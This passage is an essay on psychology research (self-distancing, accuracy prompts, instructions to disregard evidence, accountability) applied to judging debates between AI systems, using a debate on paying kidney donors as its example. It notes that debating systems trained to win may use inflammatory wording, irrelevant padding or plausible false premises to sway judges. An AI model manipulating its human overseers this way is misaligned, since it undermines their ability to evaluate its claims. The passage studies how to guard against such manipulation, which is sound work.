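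Distance might improve a judge's reasoning even if it doesn't calm her. Bremner tested this with a task much like debate. Participants read an essay praising Barack Obama by a writer who had been told to take that side, then rated the writer's real attitude from −4 (against Obama) to 4 (for him). People usually infer that the writer believes what the essay says, even when they know that someone else chose the position. Psychologists call this the correspondence bias.

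Before giving a rating, some participants wrote for a few minutes about what they thought and felt about the author. In the first experiment, with 137 people, those who wrote in the third person gave an average rating of 1.63, compared with 2.80 for everyone else. Among the 549 people recruited for the second experiment, those who called themselves "you", "he" or "she" also gave lower ratings, but the effect was smaller (0.29 standard deviations).

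The first experiment included a group who wrote without any instructions about pronouns, and their average was 2.35. Given the size of the groups and the spread of the ratings, the gap between 2.35 and 1.63 could easily be due to chance. The second experiment left out this group, so writing naturally about one's thoughts might have had some of the same effect.

Bremner's design also lacked an essay whose author had freely chosen to praise Obama. A discerning judge would rate that author as a strong supporter and the author who had not chosen freely as uncertain. If third-person writing simply makes ratings more moderate, it would lower both.

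Still, the bias matters in debates where the rules assign each system a side. The system defending payment for kidneys does so because that is its task, so its speeches are weak evidence of whether it has contempt for anyone. If writing about "Maria's" impression of that debater reminds the judge of this, an attack on its character should sway her less. But Bremner's experiment didn't make participants angry, so we don't know whether the effect would hold for outraged judges.

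### Does distance make verdicts harsher?

Taking an outsider's view can make a judge harsher rather than milder. In *Look at yourself!* (2013), Agerström and colleagues report two experiments in which people thought about their own morally questionable acts. Those who pictured the act from outside judged themselves more harshly than those who pictured it through their own eyes, partly because the outside view led them to think about the act more abstractly.

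This fits construal level theory, which holds that people think about nearby events in concrete detail and distant ones in abstract terms. The distance can be in time, in space, between people, or between the real and the hypothetical. Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008) argued that distance should give moral principles more weight, because principles are abstract while the details that might excuse an act are concrete. For example, someone thinking about an affair between siblings from close up may notice that they used contraception and did it only once, details she would overlook from a distance. In their experiments, people did judge distant wrongs more harshly and distant good deeds more favourably.

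In the kidney debate, a judge would then give more weight to the principle that nobody should sell parts of the body, and less to the details of how a regulator would screen donors. A distancing prompt would therefore favour one side, regardless of who had used inflammatory language.

Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, tried to extend these findings but got the opposite result. They put students at Northwestern University into an abstract or a concrete frame of mind before asking them to judge various acts. In one abstract task, for example, students explained why they would improve their health, then why they wanted that, and so on. In the concrete version, they explained how they would do it in more and more detail. The table shows the students' average judgments. Higher numbers mean harsher condemnation, except in the row on good deeds, where they mean more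 praise. The scales differ between rows.

| What the students judged, and how the experiment varied their thinking | Students | Abstract or distant | Concrete or near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four taboo or dishonest acts, after "why" or "how" questions | 34 | 2.55 | 3.67 |
| Two misdeeds among students, after the same questions | 46 | 4.17 | 4.52 |
| Two good deeds, after the same questions | 32 | 4.03 | 4.75 |
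| The four taboo or dishonest acts, after naming categories or examples | 42 | 2.64 | 3.45 |
| Three of those acts, set a year from now or tomorrow | 36 | 3.48 | 2.04 |

In Gong and Medin's first four experiments, abstract thinking made judgments less extreme. The fifth repeated one of Eyal and colleagues' experiments, and Gong and Medin state that it also found milder judgments of distant acts. But the averages they print show harsher judgments of distant acts, as Eyal and colleagues would predict. Either the two averages are swapped or the conclusion is mistaken, so it is safer not to count this experiment for either side.

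All five experiments were small. Eyal also repeated two of Gong and Medin's experiments with Israeli participants. One result was in the same direction as Gong and Medin's but was not statistically significant, and the other showed little effect. Žeželj and Jokić (2014) then ran four larger replications in Serbia. Distance in time had no consistent effect, greater social distance made judgments harsher, and abstract thinking made them milder. This suggests that distance and abstraction are not interchangeable, even though the theory connects them.

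Self-distancing may also work differently. Eyal and colleagues made the act itself more distant, whereas Maria steps back only from her own reaction. Agerström and colleagues changed the viewpoint, which is closer to what Maria does, but their participants were judging themselves. People know their own excuses well, and an outside view may simply make those excuses less prominent. Maria is judging a clinic that deceived its donors, and she has no such excuses in mind for it.

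Gainsburg, Sowden and colleagues (2022), in *Distanced self-talk increases rational self-interest*, found that distance can also change a moral choice by leading people to keep more money for themselves. They used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum such as $10 with a stranger who has no say. Across three experiments with 774 people, players who thought about the decision using their own name kept $7.30 on average, and those who used "I" kept $6.78. The effect was small, and the largest experiment, with 398 people, found almost no difference. The study again had no group without instructions.

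In the third experiment the players also wrote about their decision. Those who used their own name wrote less about other people and about moral principles such as fairness, and their reduced attention to principles statistically accounted for about a third of the extra money they kept. A debate judge has no money at stake, but if she used her own name she too might pay less attention to fairness, and so give less weight to the objection that most donors would be poor. Eyal and colleagues predict almost the opposite, that distance makes principles count for more.

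Gainsburg and colleagues also review studies that are more encouraging for a judge. In one set, people imagined that someone close to them had committed a crime, and those who used distanced self-talk were less willing to lie to protect that person. In another, self-distancing was associated with less extreme political views. Gainsburg and colleagues suggest that distance helps people do whatever serves their goals in the situation. If so, its effect on a judge may depend on what she thinks her task is, so the prompt should tell her that it is to decide which side has the better case.

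The evidence is too mixed to safely predict which side of the kidney debate a distancing prompt would help. An experimenter could find out by giving the prompt to judges who read the neutral version. That version has no inflammatory wording to correct for, so any change in the verdicts would show that the prompt itself favours a side.

### Reappraisal as an alternative

Psychologists often treat distancing as one form of reappraisal, which changes what an event means to a person. Another form is reinterpretation, or thinking of a different explanation for the event. *Unpacking reappraisal* pooled behavioural results for both and found that each made people feel less bad than when they didn't try to control their emotions. The average effect of distancing was somewhat larger, but the difference could be due to chance. Results for distancing also varied more between studies, perhaps because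 experimenters mean different things by it.

One reason to consider reappraisal for debate judges is that researchers have tested it on moral judgments of other people's acts. Feinberg and colleagues (2012) found that people who tended to reappraise their emotions made fewer judgments that followed their first intuition when given dilemmas that provoke disgust. In another experiment, participants who practised reappraisal while watching an upsetting film then reacted less strongly to the dilemmas and made fewer intuitive judgments than those who just watched it.

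This is more relevant to a judge than most distancing research, but like the sibling scenario, it concerns disgust, not outrage. Giving fewer intuitive answers also isn't necessarily an improvement, because someone who used reappraisal to stop being angry about a real fraud would also be departing from her intuition.

Reinterpretation is also hard to make neutral. To calm Maria's anger at a clinic, an instruction might suggest that the staff had misunderstood the risks themselves. That excuse might be false, and nobody in the debate has offered it. Distancing doesn't change the account of what happened, which is a good reason to prefer it even though the evidence for its effect on moral judgment is weaker.

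A designer could instead have Maria reinterpret the wording. She might remind herself that a system trained to win wrote the word "monstrous", and that the opposing system would have used it too if it had helped. This changes what the word means to her without changing what the clinic did, and it applies equally to both sides. But she might become cynical and discount a true accusation because it came in strong language. The earlier comparison between clinics that hid the risks and clinics that disclosed them would show whether this happened.

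## Do accuracy prompts help with morally charged claims?

An accuracy prompt directs attention only to whether each side's claims are true, unlike a warning about heated wording. Psychologists developed these prompts to stop people from sharing false news on social media, where they have a small but fairly reliable effect. They would probably do less for a debate judge, who already knows her task is to work out who is right.

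### The inattention account

People often share news they could have recognised as false. *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (Pennycook, Epstein and Mosleh, 2021) reports an experiment that, according to MIT News, used 1,015 participants and 36 news stories. Participants deciding what to share were 19.3 percentage points more willing to share stories that fit their politics than stories that didn't, but only 5.9 points more willing to share true stories than false ones. Among participants who rated accuracy instead, truth mattered much more and politics mattered less.

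Someone who shares a false story may believe it, may know it is false and share it for political reasons, or may not be thinking about truth at all. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, describe the last possibility with a model of limited attention. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a user gives a story 3 points for embarrassing the other party and subtracts 5 if she thinks it is false. If she considers both, she scores a story she recognises as false at −2 and doesn't share it. If she doesn't think about whether the story is true, she scores it at 3 and shares it.

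A prompt can change her decision without teaching her anything, because she already had the knowledge and the preference. But it won't help if she believes the story, or if embarrassing the other party is worth 8 points to her.

Nieman Lab (2021) reports that the researchers attributed 51.2% of decisions to share false headlines to inattention, 33.1% to mistaken belief and 15.8% to partisanship. Nearly 60% of surveyed participants said it was extremely important to share only accurate content, but they may have said so because it sounds good. Experiments that change what people attend to are a better test of whether inattention explains the sharing.

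### The standard experiment

Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) followed the usual procedure in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions*. A random half of the participants first judged whether one headline on an unrelated topic was accurate, which the researchers presented as a pretest. All participants then rated, on a six-point scale, how likely they would be to share each of 15 true and 15 false headlines about COVID-19. The opening question contained no information about those 30 headlines, so if it improved people's choices, it probably did so by bringing accuracy to mind.

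*Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread* (2022) pools all 20 accuracy-prompt experiments that Pennycook and Rand's group ran between 2017 and 2020, including unpublished ones, with 26,863 participants in total. The table shows average willingness to share, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Discernment is willingness to share true headlines minus willingness to share false ones.

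| | False headlines | True headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 34.1 | 39.6 | 5.5 |
| Accuracy prompt | 30.9 | 40.4 | 9.5 |

Pennycook and Rand estimate that the prompts improved discernment by 3.8 points, mostly by making people less willing to share false headlines. They also express this as a 72% increase, which is large because discernment was so low to begin with. If the ratings were yes-or-no decisions, people would share 31 of every 100 false headlines after a prompt, compared with 34 without one.

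The exact form of the prompt didn't seem to matter much. Rating a single headline raised discernment by 3.4 points. Prompts without a headline rating, such as asking people how important it is to share only accurate news, raised it by 3.9. Combining headline ratings with further ratings or other prompts raised it by 5.4, though in a different set of experiments. *Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online* also identifies several kinds of prompt that work. The one closest to a check on outrage asks people how important it is to share only news they have thought about in a reasoned rather than an emotional way. Only one of the 20 experiments tested it on its own.

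*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* reported that an accuracy prompt nearly tripled discernment, but an independent replication by Roozenbeek and colleagues found a smaller effect. They found no clear effect among their first 701 participants, and their plan then required them to recruit 882 more. In the combined sample, the prompt raised discernment by 1.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.7). They didn't correct for testing the data twice, so the evidence is weaker than the interval suggests.

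People who got no prompt were more discerning in the replication than in the original study, perhaps because they had become more alert to false claims about COVID-19. That left less for a prompt to improve. Pennycook and Rand similarly found that prompts had smaller effects for sets of headlines that people already judged accurately. This suggests that prompts may help debate judges less, since judges should already be more attentive to truth than someone scrolling through social media.

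### Persistence, politics and field trials

In the pooled data, a prompt still worked after 20 or 30 headlines, though its effect was 6.5 points for the first four and 4.5 points for the rest. Roozenbeek and colleagues, however, found tentative signs that the effect was concentrated in the first several headlines. These sessions last minutes, so we can't tell from either result whether a prompt in the morning would help a judge in the afternoon. Repeating the prompt before every debate may not keep it effective, because people seem to respond less to such nudges the more often they see them, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association.

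Results also differ on whether prompts work equally well across the political spectrum. In Pennycook and Rand's more representative samples, neither ideology nor party made a clear difference. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the effect was 2.2 points smaller for people who preferred the Republican Party, but still positive. Roozenbeek and colleagues found an effect of 2.0 points for Democrats and 0.8 for Republicans, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The consensus statement mentions a study in which prompts had no effect on American conservatives and Spanish far-right voters.

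Researchers have also tested accuracy prompts on social media. Pennycook and colleagues sent prompts to Twitter users who had shared links to the far-right sites Breitbart or Infowars, and these users then shared higher-quality news. Lin, Garro and their co-authors used advertisements to remind people to think about accuracy, in randomised trials with about 33 million people on Facebook and 76,000 on Twitter. The reminders reduced the sharing of misinformation on both platforms. These trials are good evidence that the effect exists outside surveys, but a trial with 33 million people can detect an effect far too small to matter to a judge.

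### Does outrage make people care less about truth?

Most of the headlines in these experiments were not chosen to make people angry. McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) studied news that provokes outrage in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*. They define outrage as a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived moral wrong. Using over a million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets, they compared news from untrustworthy and trustworthy sources. The untrustworthy sources drew more outrage, and people shared outrage-provoking links more widely whether or not the source was trustworthy.

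In two experiments, participants saw 20 headlines, some true and some false, half of which had provoked outrage in a pilot test. In one, 730 people were more willing to share the outrageous headlines, and the increase was about the same for true and false ones. In the other, 745 people rated the headlines' accuracy, and outrage had no clear effect on how well they told true from false.

That null result is imprecise. On average, people rated true headlines 0.65 higher for accuracy than false ones. The estimated effect of outrage on this gap was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.38 to 0.68, so outrage could have made people considerably worse or considerably better at judging truth. An improvement is plausible, because McLoughlin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that emotional reactions to headlines improve discernment.

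The evidence that outraged people care less about accuracy is indirect. McLoughlin and colleagues found that Facebook links with more angry reactions also had more shares from people who hadn't opened them, and so couldn't have checked the articles. But they found a similar pattern for every other emotional reaction, including love and sadness, so it isn't specific to outrage.

They conclude that accuracy prompts may do little against outrageous misinformation, because people also share it to show loyalty or take a moral stand. In the earlier illustration, outrage would raise the value of sharing a story from 3 points to 8, and remembering that the story is false would no longer stop the user. However, outrage might make her forget to consider whether the story is true, in which case a prompt should work well. William Brady, one of the researchers, seems to suggest this in Northwestern University's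 *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online, new Northwestern study suggests* (2024), where he describes people as "paying less attention to the accuracy of the information". Pennycook and Rand also suggest that emotional or moral content may be especially distracting, and that prompts may help most with it.

McLoughlin and colleagues didn't test a prompt, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right. An experimenter could repeat their sharing experiment and give half of the participants an accuracy prompt first. The prompt should improve discernment at least as much for outrageous headlines as for others if outrage mainly distracts people, but less if outrage gives them another reason to share.

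### When people are already judging truth

A debate judge's task is closer to rating accuracy than to deciding what to share. Two sets of experiments tried to improve accuracy ratings directly, by giving people time to think or paying them for correct answers.

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, had people rate each of 16 political headlines twice. Participants gave the first answer within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, and the second with no time limit or memory task. A separate group answered only once, at their own pace. About 1,000 people took part, and another 623 took part in a similar experiment with politically neutral headlines.

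When people could deliberate, they believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones. Their bias towards headlines that suited their politics stayed the same. This counts against the theory that people use deliberation to defend their side, at least for factual claims. It is also mildly reassuring about the risk that a judge given more time would use it to rationalise her anger.

But the experiment doesn't show that a judge needs more time than she would normally take. Participants who answered twice were no more discerning in their final answers than those who answered once without hurry. For headlines that went against their politics, they were less discerning, apparently because their rushed first answers influenced their final ones. This is another reason for a judge to think about the evidence before committing herself.

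*Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 3,364 American adults. Participants rated the accuracy of eight true and eight false political headlines, and some could earn up to a dollar for correct answers. In the first experiment, payment raised the average score from 10.4 to 11.0 out of 16, equivalent to a rise in discernment from 30 to 38 percentage points.

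Nearly all of the gain came from true headlines that favoured the other party. Participants accepted 38% of these without payment and 52% with it. Payment had no clear effect on belief in false headlines. If this carries over to debate, an incentive to be accurate would mainly make a judge more willing to accept true claims from the side she dislikes. In the kidney debate, she might concede that paying donors would increase their number, even while she was angry at the system making the argument.

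Participants may have guessed what fact-checkers would say without believing it themselves. To test this, Rathje and colleagues added an unpaid appeal to the fourth experiment. Participants read that most people value accuracy and that sharing false content harms a person's reputation. The researchers also told them to be as accurate as possible and promised feedback on their answers. Acceptance of true headlines from the other side rose from 35% to 44%. But the improvement in overall discernment was about half as large as with payment and could have been due to chance (p = 0.221).

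Motives can also make judgments less accurate. In the second experiment, paying people to predict which headlines their political allies would like made them worse at telling true headlines from false ones. People paid both for predicting allies' reactions and for judging accuracy also did worse than people paid only for accuracy. A judge who expects her friends to read her verdict may face a similar conflict, even if nobody pays her to please them.

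### Would a reminder add anything for a debate judge?

The headline experiments suggest that a plain reminder can help only a little. Without any prompt or payment, Rathje and colleagues' participants had a discernment of 30 points when they judged accuracy, while Pennycook and Rand's had 5.5 when they decided what to share. This comparison is rough because the headlines and participants differed, but *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* likewise found that people discern much less well when asked about sharing than when asked about accuracy. A prompt seems to work by bringing the question of accuracy into a decision about something else. A judge who has just read two sides argue over what is true already faces that question, so a reminder, like an instruction to be impartial, tells her to do what she probably thinks she is already doing.

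Her verdict isn't exactly an accuracy rating, though. When one debater has called payment for kidneys a monstrous trade, ruling for the other side may feel like endorsing the trade. The judge might then believe most of what the other debater said but rule against payment to show where she stands, much as people share a headline to take a moral position. In that case her beliefs would be sounder than her verdict, and a reminder about accuracy could help.

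An experimenter can check for this by giving judges either the heated or the neutral version of the kidney debate. Half of each group gives a verdict, and the other half rates how likely each side's factual claims are to be true. If the heated wording raises the share of verdicts against payment by 20 percentage points but leaves the ratings unchanged, then a reminder to rely on factual beliefs might reduce that difference. If the wording also makes judges doubt that payment would increase donation, reminding them to consult their beliefs won't remove that doubt.

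### Aiming the prompt at factual premises

A general reminder to consider what is true helps little when a dispute is over values. But most moral arguments also depend on factual claims, and a prompt can ask about those. The table gives prompts of this kind for the kidney debate.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What the prompt could ask |
|---|---|---|
| More donors would come forward if hospitals paid them | Factual | How likely is this, and what evidence did each side give? |
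| Most paid donors would be poor | Factual | How likely is this, and what evidence did each side give? |
| Poor donors would underrate the risk | Factual | How likely is this, even if a regulator screened donors? |
| It is wrong to buy a kidney from someone who underrates the risk | Value | No accuracy question |
| Only someone with contempt for the poor could defend payment | Factual, about motives | If this were true, would it make the policy worse? |
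| The trade is monstrous | Value | Which of the factual claims does this depend on? |

A judge who rates the premises separately may find that an argument is weaker than it felt. The objection to payment is that most donors would be poor people who underrate the risk. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that most donors would be poor, but only a 30% chance that poor donors would underrate the risk after screening. The objection requires both claims to be true, so she can't consistently give it more than a 30% chance of being right about the facts. If the two claims are independent, the chance is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. An angry judge who considers the objection only as a whole may not notice how much it depends on the claim about risk.

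The prompt could then include the question, "If you learned that this claim was false, would your verdict change?" A judge who answers no for every factual claim is basing her verdict on her values or her anger. Her answers don't show which, but they do show that more evidence about donors won't settle the matter for her.

A designer would have to write the prompt to cover both sides' premises equally. A prompt about only the objection's premises might reduce verdicts against payment even among judges who weren't angry.

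A simpler option may be to warn judges about a feature that false claims tend to share. In an experiment in *Good news or bad news*, researchers told high-school students that positive content was more likely to be misinformation. The students became much less willing to share false items and slightly less willing to share true ones. In a debate, the equivalent would be to warn judges that inflammatory claims are often false, and McLoughlin and colleagues' data give some support for that claim on social media. But a judge who followed the warning would also discount true accusations, and debaters could learn to put their false claims in mild language.

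Questions about specific premises avoid that problem, but they work only if the judge can recognise a false premise when she considers it. Pennycook and Rand found that prompts reduced sharing mainly for headlines that people already found implausible (the correlation between a headline's perceived accuracy and the effect of the prompt was 0.77). A debater who learns from verdicts has an incentive to choose false premises that sound plausible, and asking the judge to rate such a premise may make her more confident in it. The prompt should therefore also ask what the opponent said against the claim, since a good rebuttal can give her the knowledge she lacks.

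A person who gets every premise right may still oppose paying donors. She might accept that payment would save lives and that regulators could protect donors, but believe that nobody should sell part of a body. An accuracy prompt does not, and should not, give her a reason to change her judgment.

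## Can judges be told to set anger aside or to justify themselves?

An accuracy prompt doesn't mention the judge's anger. A designer could address the anger openly by adding a line or two to her brief, telling her to ignore inflammatory language, to be fair, or to expect someone to ask how she reached her verdict. Plain instructions to ignore something or to be fair have mostly worked poorly in experiments, though better wording helps. Expecting to explain a decision reduced the influence of anger in one experiment, but it can also make people defend a verdict they have already reached.

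### Telling jurors to disregard something

American court judges routinely give instructions like these. When a jury hears inadmissible evidence, the judge tells the jurors to disregard it. When jurors may use evidence for one purpose but not another, the judge gives a limiting instruction. For example, she might let them use a photograph of a wound to work out which weapon made it, but warn them not to convict because the picture upset them.

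Edwards and Bryan (1997), in *Judgmental Biases Produced by Instructions to Disregard*, found that telling mock jurors to disregard emotional evidence can increase its influence. The proposed explanation is that jurors try to suppress the thought but fail, because they have to keep checking that they aren't having it, and the checking brings it back. Emotional evidence may be especially hard to suppress because the feeling outlasts the words and can remind jurors of them. A judge who tries to ignore the word "monstrous" could end up thinking about it more than if her brief had never mentioned it.

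Telling people not to feel angry doesn't seem to help either. In an interview with Drexler (*Science of Decisions*, 2009), Jennifer Lerner, one of the psychologists behind the film experiment on unpunished wrongs, lists "Don't be mad" among the things that don't work.

In *Intentionally Biased*, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) argue instead that such instructions fail because people don't want to ignore information, even though they often can. In their mock trial, a man was accused of killing his ex-wife and a neighbour. The evidence was weak, apart from a phone call in which he confessed. When the judge told jurors to ignore the call because the recording was unreliable, many voted not guilty. When her reason was that the police had no warrant to intercept it, many more voted guilty, presumably because they still believed the confession.

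Up to this point, the study repeated a 1997 experiment by Kassin and Sommers. Dietvorst and Simonsohn then had the court judge explain what could happen if courts allowed searches without a warrant, and guilty votes fell. The more detailed the explanation, the more likely jurors were to disregard the call, according to Chicago Booth's *You Can't Ignore What You Already Know*.

Giving judges a reason to ignore inflammatory language might help if they are unwilling to ignore it, but it won't help much if they are unable to. The mock trial supports unwillingness as the explanation, but only for a confession, which jurors can leave out of their reasoning without controlling a feeling, so anger may be different. An experimenter could give judges the heated kidney debate with no instruction, a bare instruction to ignore strong language, or the same instruction with a reason, and have half of each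 group remember a long number while they decide. If failed suppression is the problem, the bare instruction should backfire most among judges who are remembering the number.

A judge may also be right to refuse to set her anger aside when it is warranted. An instruction to ignore "emotional material" doesn't distinguish between the word "monstrous" and evidence that clinics hid the risks of surgery.

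### Gruesome photographs

Research on gruesome photographs is more relevant to outrage, because the pictures can make jurors angry at the defendant. In *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006) varied the photographs and the written descriptions in a murder case. Gruesome descriptions changed neither the jurors' emotions nor their verdicts, but photographs appeared to make conviction much more likely. The conviction rate was 8.8% without photographs, 38.2% with neutral photographs of the crime scene and 41.2% with gruesome ones, according to Wisconsin Law Journal's *The grim power of grim evidence* (2007).

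Most of the difference seems to come from seeing any photograph, perhaps because pictures make the prosecution's story easier to believe. Neutral photographs raised convictions by 29 percentage points, and gruesome ones added only another 3. The three percentages fit groups of 34 people, in which case the last increase would be a single juror. These results weigh against the Wisconsin Law Journal's suggestion that anger explains the difference.

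*The Influence of Limiting Instructions on Processing and Judgments of Emotionally Evocative Evidence* tested whether an instruction can correct for the effect of emotionally evocative pictures on 108 mock jurors in a simulated murder trial. Some received a limiting instruction before the evidence, some after it and some not at all. Court judges usually tell jurors in such trials to examine the evidence dispassionately, which is close to telling a debate judge to set her anger aside. Jurors who received the instruction before the evidence convicted significantly less often than those in the other two groups.

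That may only show that the early instruction made jurors more lenient. The gruesome photographs made jurors feel more compassion for the victim but didn't affect their verdicts, so overall there was no bias in the verdicts for the instruction to remove. Jurors who got it early also interpreted the evidence in the defendant's favour. The same instruction in a debate judge's brief might therefore help whichever side is accused of something, whether or not it is guilty.

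Changing the material jurors see may work better than instructing them. CONCEPT's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone* describes an experiment in which gruesome colour photographs increased convictions by disgusting the jurors, but the same photographs in black and white did not. A second experiment, with 354 people, replicated this and also found that jurors who saw the gruesome colour photographs were less discerning, because they responded less to whether the defence evidence was strong or weak.

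Rewriting a debate's speeches in neutral language before the judge reads them would be the equivalent of printing in black and white. The judge would then have no anger to suppress, although editors might still disagree about what to cut.

### Being fair and considering the opposite

An instruction to be fair, like a plain reminder about accuracy, gives most judges little guidance on how to do so. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared it with an instruction that names a specific mental step in *Considering the opposite*. They ran two experiments, one on how people evaluate new evidence about a social issue and one on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

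The first experiment concerned the death penalty. People who feel strongly about it tend to find fault with research that contradicts them and accept similar research that supports them. Lord and colleagues told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if identical methods had produced the opposite result. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to be fair did, and the second experiment had the same outcome. In both experiments, materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice also worked better than the appeal.

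One likely reason is that people can't see their own bias by looking for it. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty reads a study critical of it and concludes that the study is weak because its sample was small. She has a real reason, so when she checks whether she is being fair, she finds nothing wrong. If she instead imagines the same small sample supporting her view, she may notice that she would have overlooked it.

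The original experiments are old, and a designer would want them repeated on angry people before relying on them. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) studied a different bias, anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. They found that experts were less affected by such a number after listing arguments against it. This supports the general strategy, but an arbitrary number provokes no anger and the experts had no moral position to protect.

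A debate judge also differs from Lord and colleagues' participants in that she has already heard an opponent argue the other side. She may still underrate that argument if she is angry. Lerner and Tiedens (2006), in *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker*, describe an experiment with arguments for raising a city sales tax. Some arguments warned of infuriating consequences, such as traffic delays, and others of sad ones, such as the suffering of infants with special needs. Angry people were more persuaded by the infuriating arguments, and sad people by the sad ones.

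In the debate over paying for kidneys, the charge that payment exploits the poor provokes anger, while the deaths of patients on the waiting list mostly provoke sadness. A judge angered by the speech about exploitation might give too little weight to the patients, even though she has read about them. Telling her to consider the other side may only make her reread the speech about the patients while still angry. It would probably be better to have her identify the argument that influenced her most and ask whether equally good evidence for the opposite conclusion would have moved her as much.

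Some arguments should pass that test. If the clinics did conceal the risks, a judge can imagine equally good evidence that they disclosed them, agree that it would have counted just as much in the clinics' favour, and keep her verdict. Merely asking her for reasons against her first impression could push her towards a more moderate verdict whether or not she was right.

### Expecting to explain a verdict

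Another approach is to tell judges that someone will ask them to explain their reasoning, without telling them how to reason. Psychologists call this accountability. In *Sober Second Thought*, Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998) showed people either a film that made them angry or one that left them in a neutral mood. In what seemed to be a separate study, the participants then decided how responsible people were for harming others and how much punishment they deserved. Some participants were anonymous, while others expected to justify their decisions.

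Goldberg and colleagues used the same four cases, including the parking attendant and the foreman, again in their later film experiment. In another of the cases, a construction worker goes home without checking the boards over a pavement, and someone falls through a gap and breaks an ankle and a collarbone. The firm had stopped paying overtime, and the worker's guidelines didn't mention checking the site. A careful judge would consider these details, though they may not excuse him.

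Angry participants used fewer of the available cues, and the angrier they were, the more they blamed and punished. Accountability made participants use more cues and weakened the link between their anger and their judgments. It doesn't seem to have calmed them, since Lerner and Shonk (2010), in *How Anger Poisons Decision Making*, report that accountable people were as angry as the others after the film but judged the defendants less harshly.

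This is good evidence of an improvement because the anger was incidental. Accountability also weakened the connection between anger and severity, so the result isn't just general leniency.

Accountability is less certain to work on outrage at the case itself. Someone who has to explain why the construction worker deserves a harsh punishment can't say that a film annoyed her. She has to find a reason in the case, and may notice that she doesn't have one. But a judge who is angry about organ sales can write "this trade exploits the poor", which may be a good reason. Explaining herself would then do little to reveal how much the wording affected her verdict. An experimenter could test this by comparing heated and neutral versions of the kidney debate, with and without a promised review.

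Tetlock and Boettger (1989) found that people who expected to justify their judgments used more information, both relevant and irrelevant, and were no better at telling the two apart. Debaters can pad their speeches with irrelevant detail, and such padding was one of the devices that swayed human judges in Liu and colleagues' debates. A judge who expects questions might therefore respond less to anger but more to padding.

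### When accountability backfires

Lerner and Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in 1999 and concluded that only some kinds encourage self-critical thought. People need to learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is interested in how people decided rather than in a particular result.

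The condition about unknown views matters because people often give an audience what it wants. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) describes how people respond to different kinds of pressure. If a judge knows that her supervisor opposes organ sales and she hasn't taken a position yet, the easiest way to prepare is to agree with him. If she doesn't know his views, she has to anticipate objections from either direction and so criticises her own reasoning in advance. But if she has already taken a position, she will tend to spend her effort defending it.

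Lerner and Tiedens associate anger with a feeling of certainty about what happened and who is to blame, so an angry judge could make up her mind during the opening speech. Telling her after the closing speeches that her verdict will be reviewed would then encourage her to defend that conclusion, even though she hasn't yet given a verdict.

Asking for written reasons too early could have the same effect. The University of Iowa's *New study shows people are reluctant to change their minds* describes students who traded real money on the box-office receipts of 18 films. They first had to explain their forecasts. Prices barely moved as receipts from the opening weekend came in, because the traders kept relying on their initial estimates. Written justification can improve performance on trick questions, but a judge who writes a justification halfway through a debate may be reluctant to abandon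 it when the other side replies.

Tetlock was cautious about applying the laboratory results when Beck (2017) interviewed him about political leaders. He thinks most forms of accountability don't help. He wants people to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and to have no earlier position to defend. Hall (2015) mentions research linking accountability to more age stereotyping and to flawed performance evaluations. A vague warning that "your verdicts will be monitored" might therefore do harm, especially if judges suspect they will lose work for disagreeing with the organiser.

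### Wording for a judge's brief

The table gives three instructions based on these findings, but nobody has tested their exact wording on a debate judge. A language-model judge could respond differently, and its prompt may already include a line such as "ignore persuasive language."

| When the judge reads it | Instruction | Evidence for the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first speech | "A reviewer may ask how you reached your verdict. The reviewer knows the subject and will not tell you which side they favour. They will ask how you weighed the arguments and will not mark you down for choosing either side." | Lerner and colleagues found that accountability weakened the effect of anger. The 1999 review supports the early announcement, the unknown views and the focus on reasoning. |
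| Before the first speech | "Developers train both systems to win, and strong language can win votes without making an argument better. When a system accuses someone, look for the evidence it gives." | Dietvorst and Simonsohn found that people comply more when they know the reason. The instruction gives the judge something to look for instead of a thought to suppress. |
| After the last speech | "Choose the argument that influenced you most. If equally good evidence had pointed the other way, would you have given it as much weight? If so, keep your view. If not, reconsider." | Lord and colleagues found that considering the opposite worked better than a general appeal to be fair. |

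The instruction about strong language is the most doubtful of the three, because it draws attention to the wording whose influence it is meant to reduce. A designer should compare it with a brief that says only, "When a system accuses someone, look for the evidence it gives."

Promising a review takes more work than adding the line of text, because the promise has to be true. Judges who never hear from a reviewer will stop believing it. But a reviewer doesn't have to question every verdict. If a judge decides 200 debates and the organiser picks 1 in 20 at random for a 15-minute conversation, the reviews take two and a half hours. The judge can't know which verdicts the organiser will pick, so she has some reason to prepare for questions about all of them. We can't tell from the experiment by Lerner and colleagues whether a 5% chance of questions is enough to change how an angry judge decides.

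## Do cost-benefit prompts change outraged verdicts, and are they neutral?

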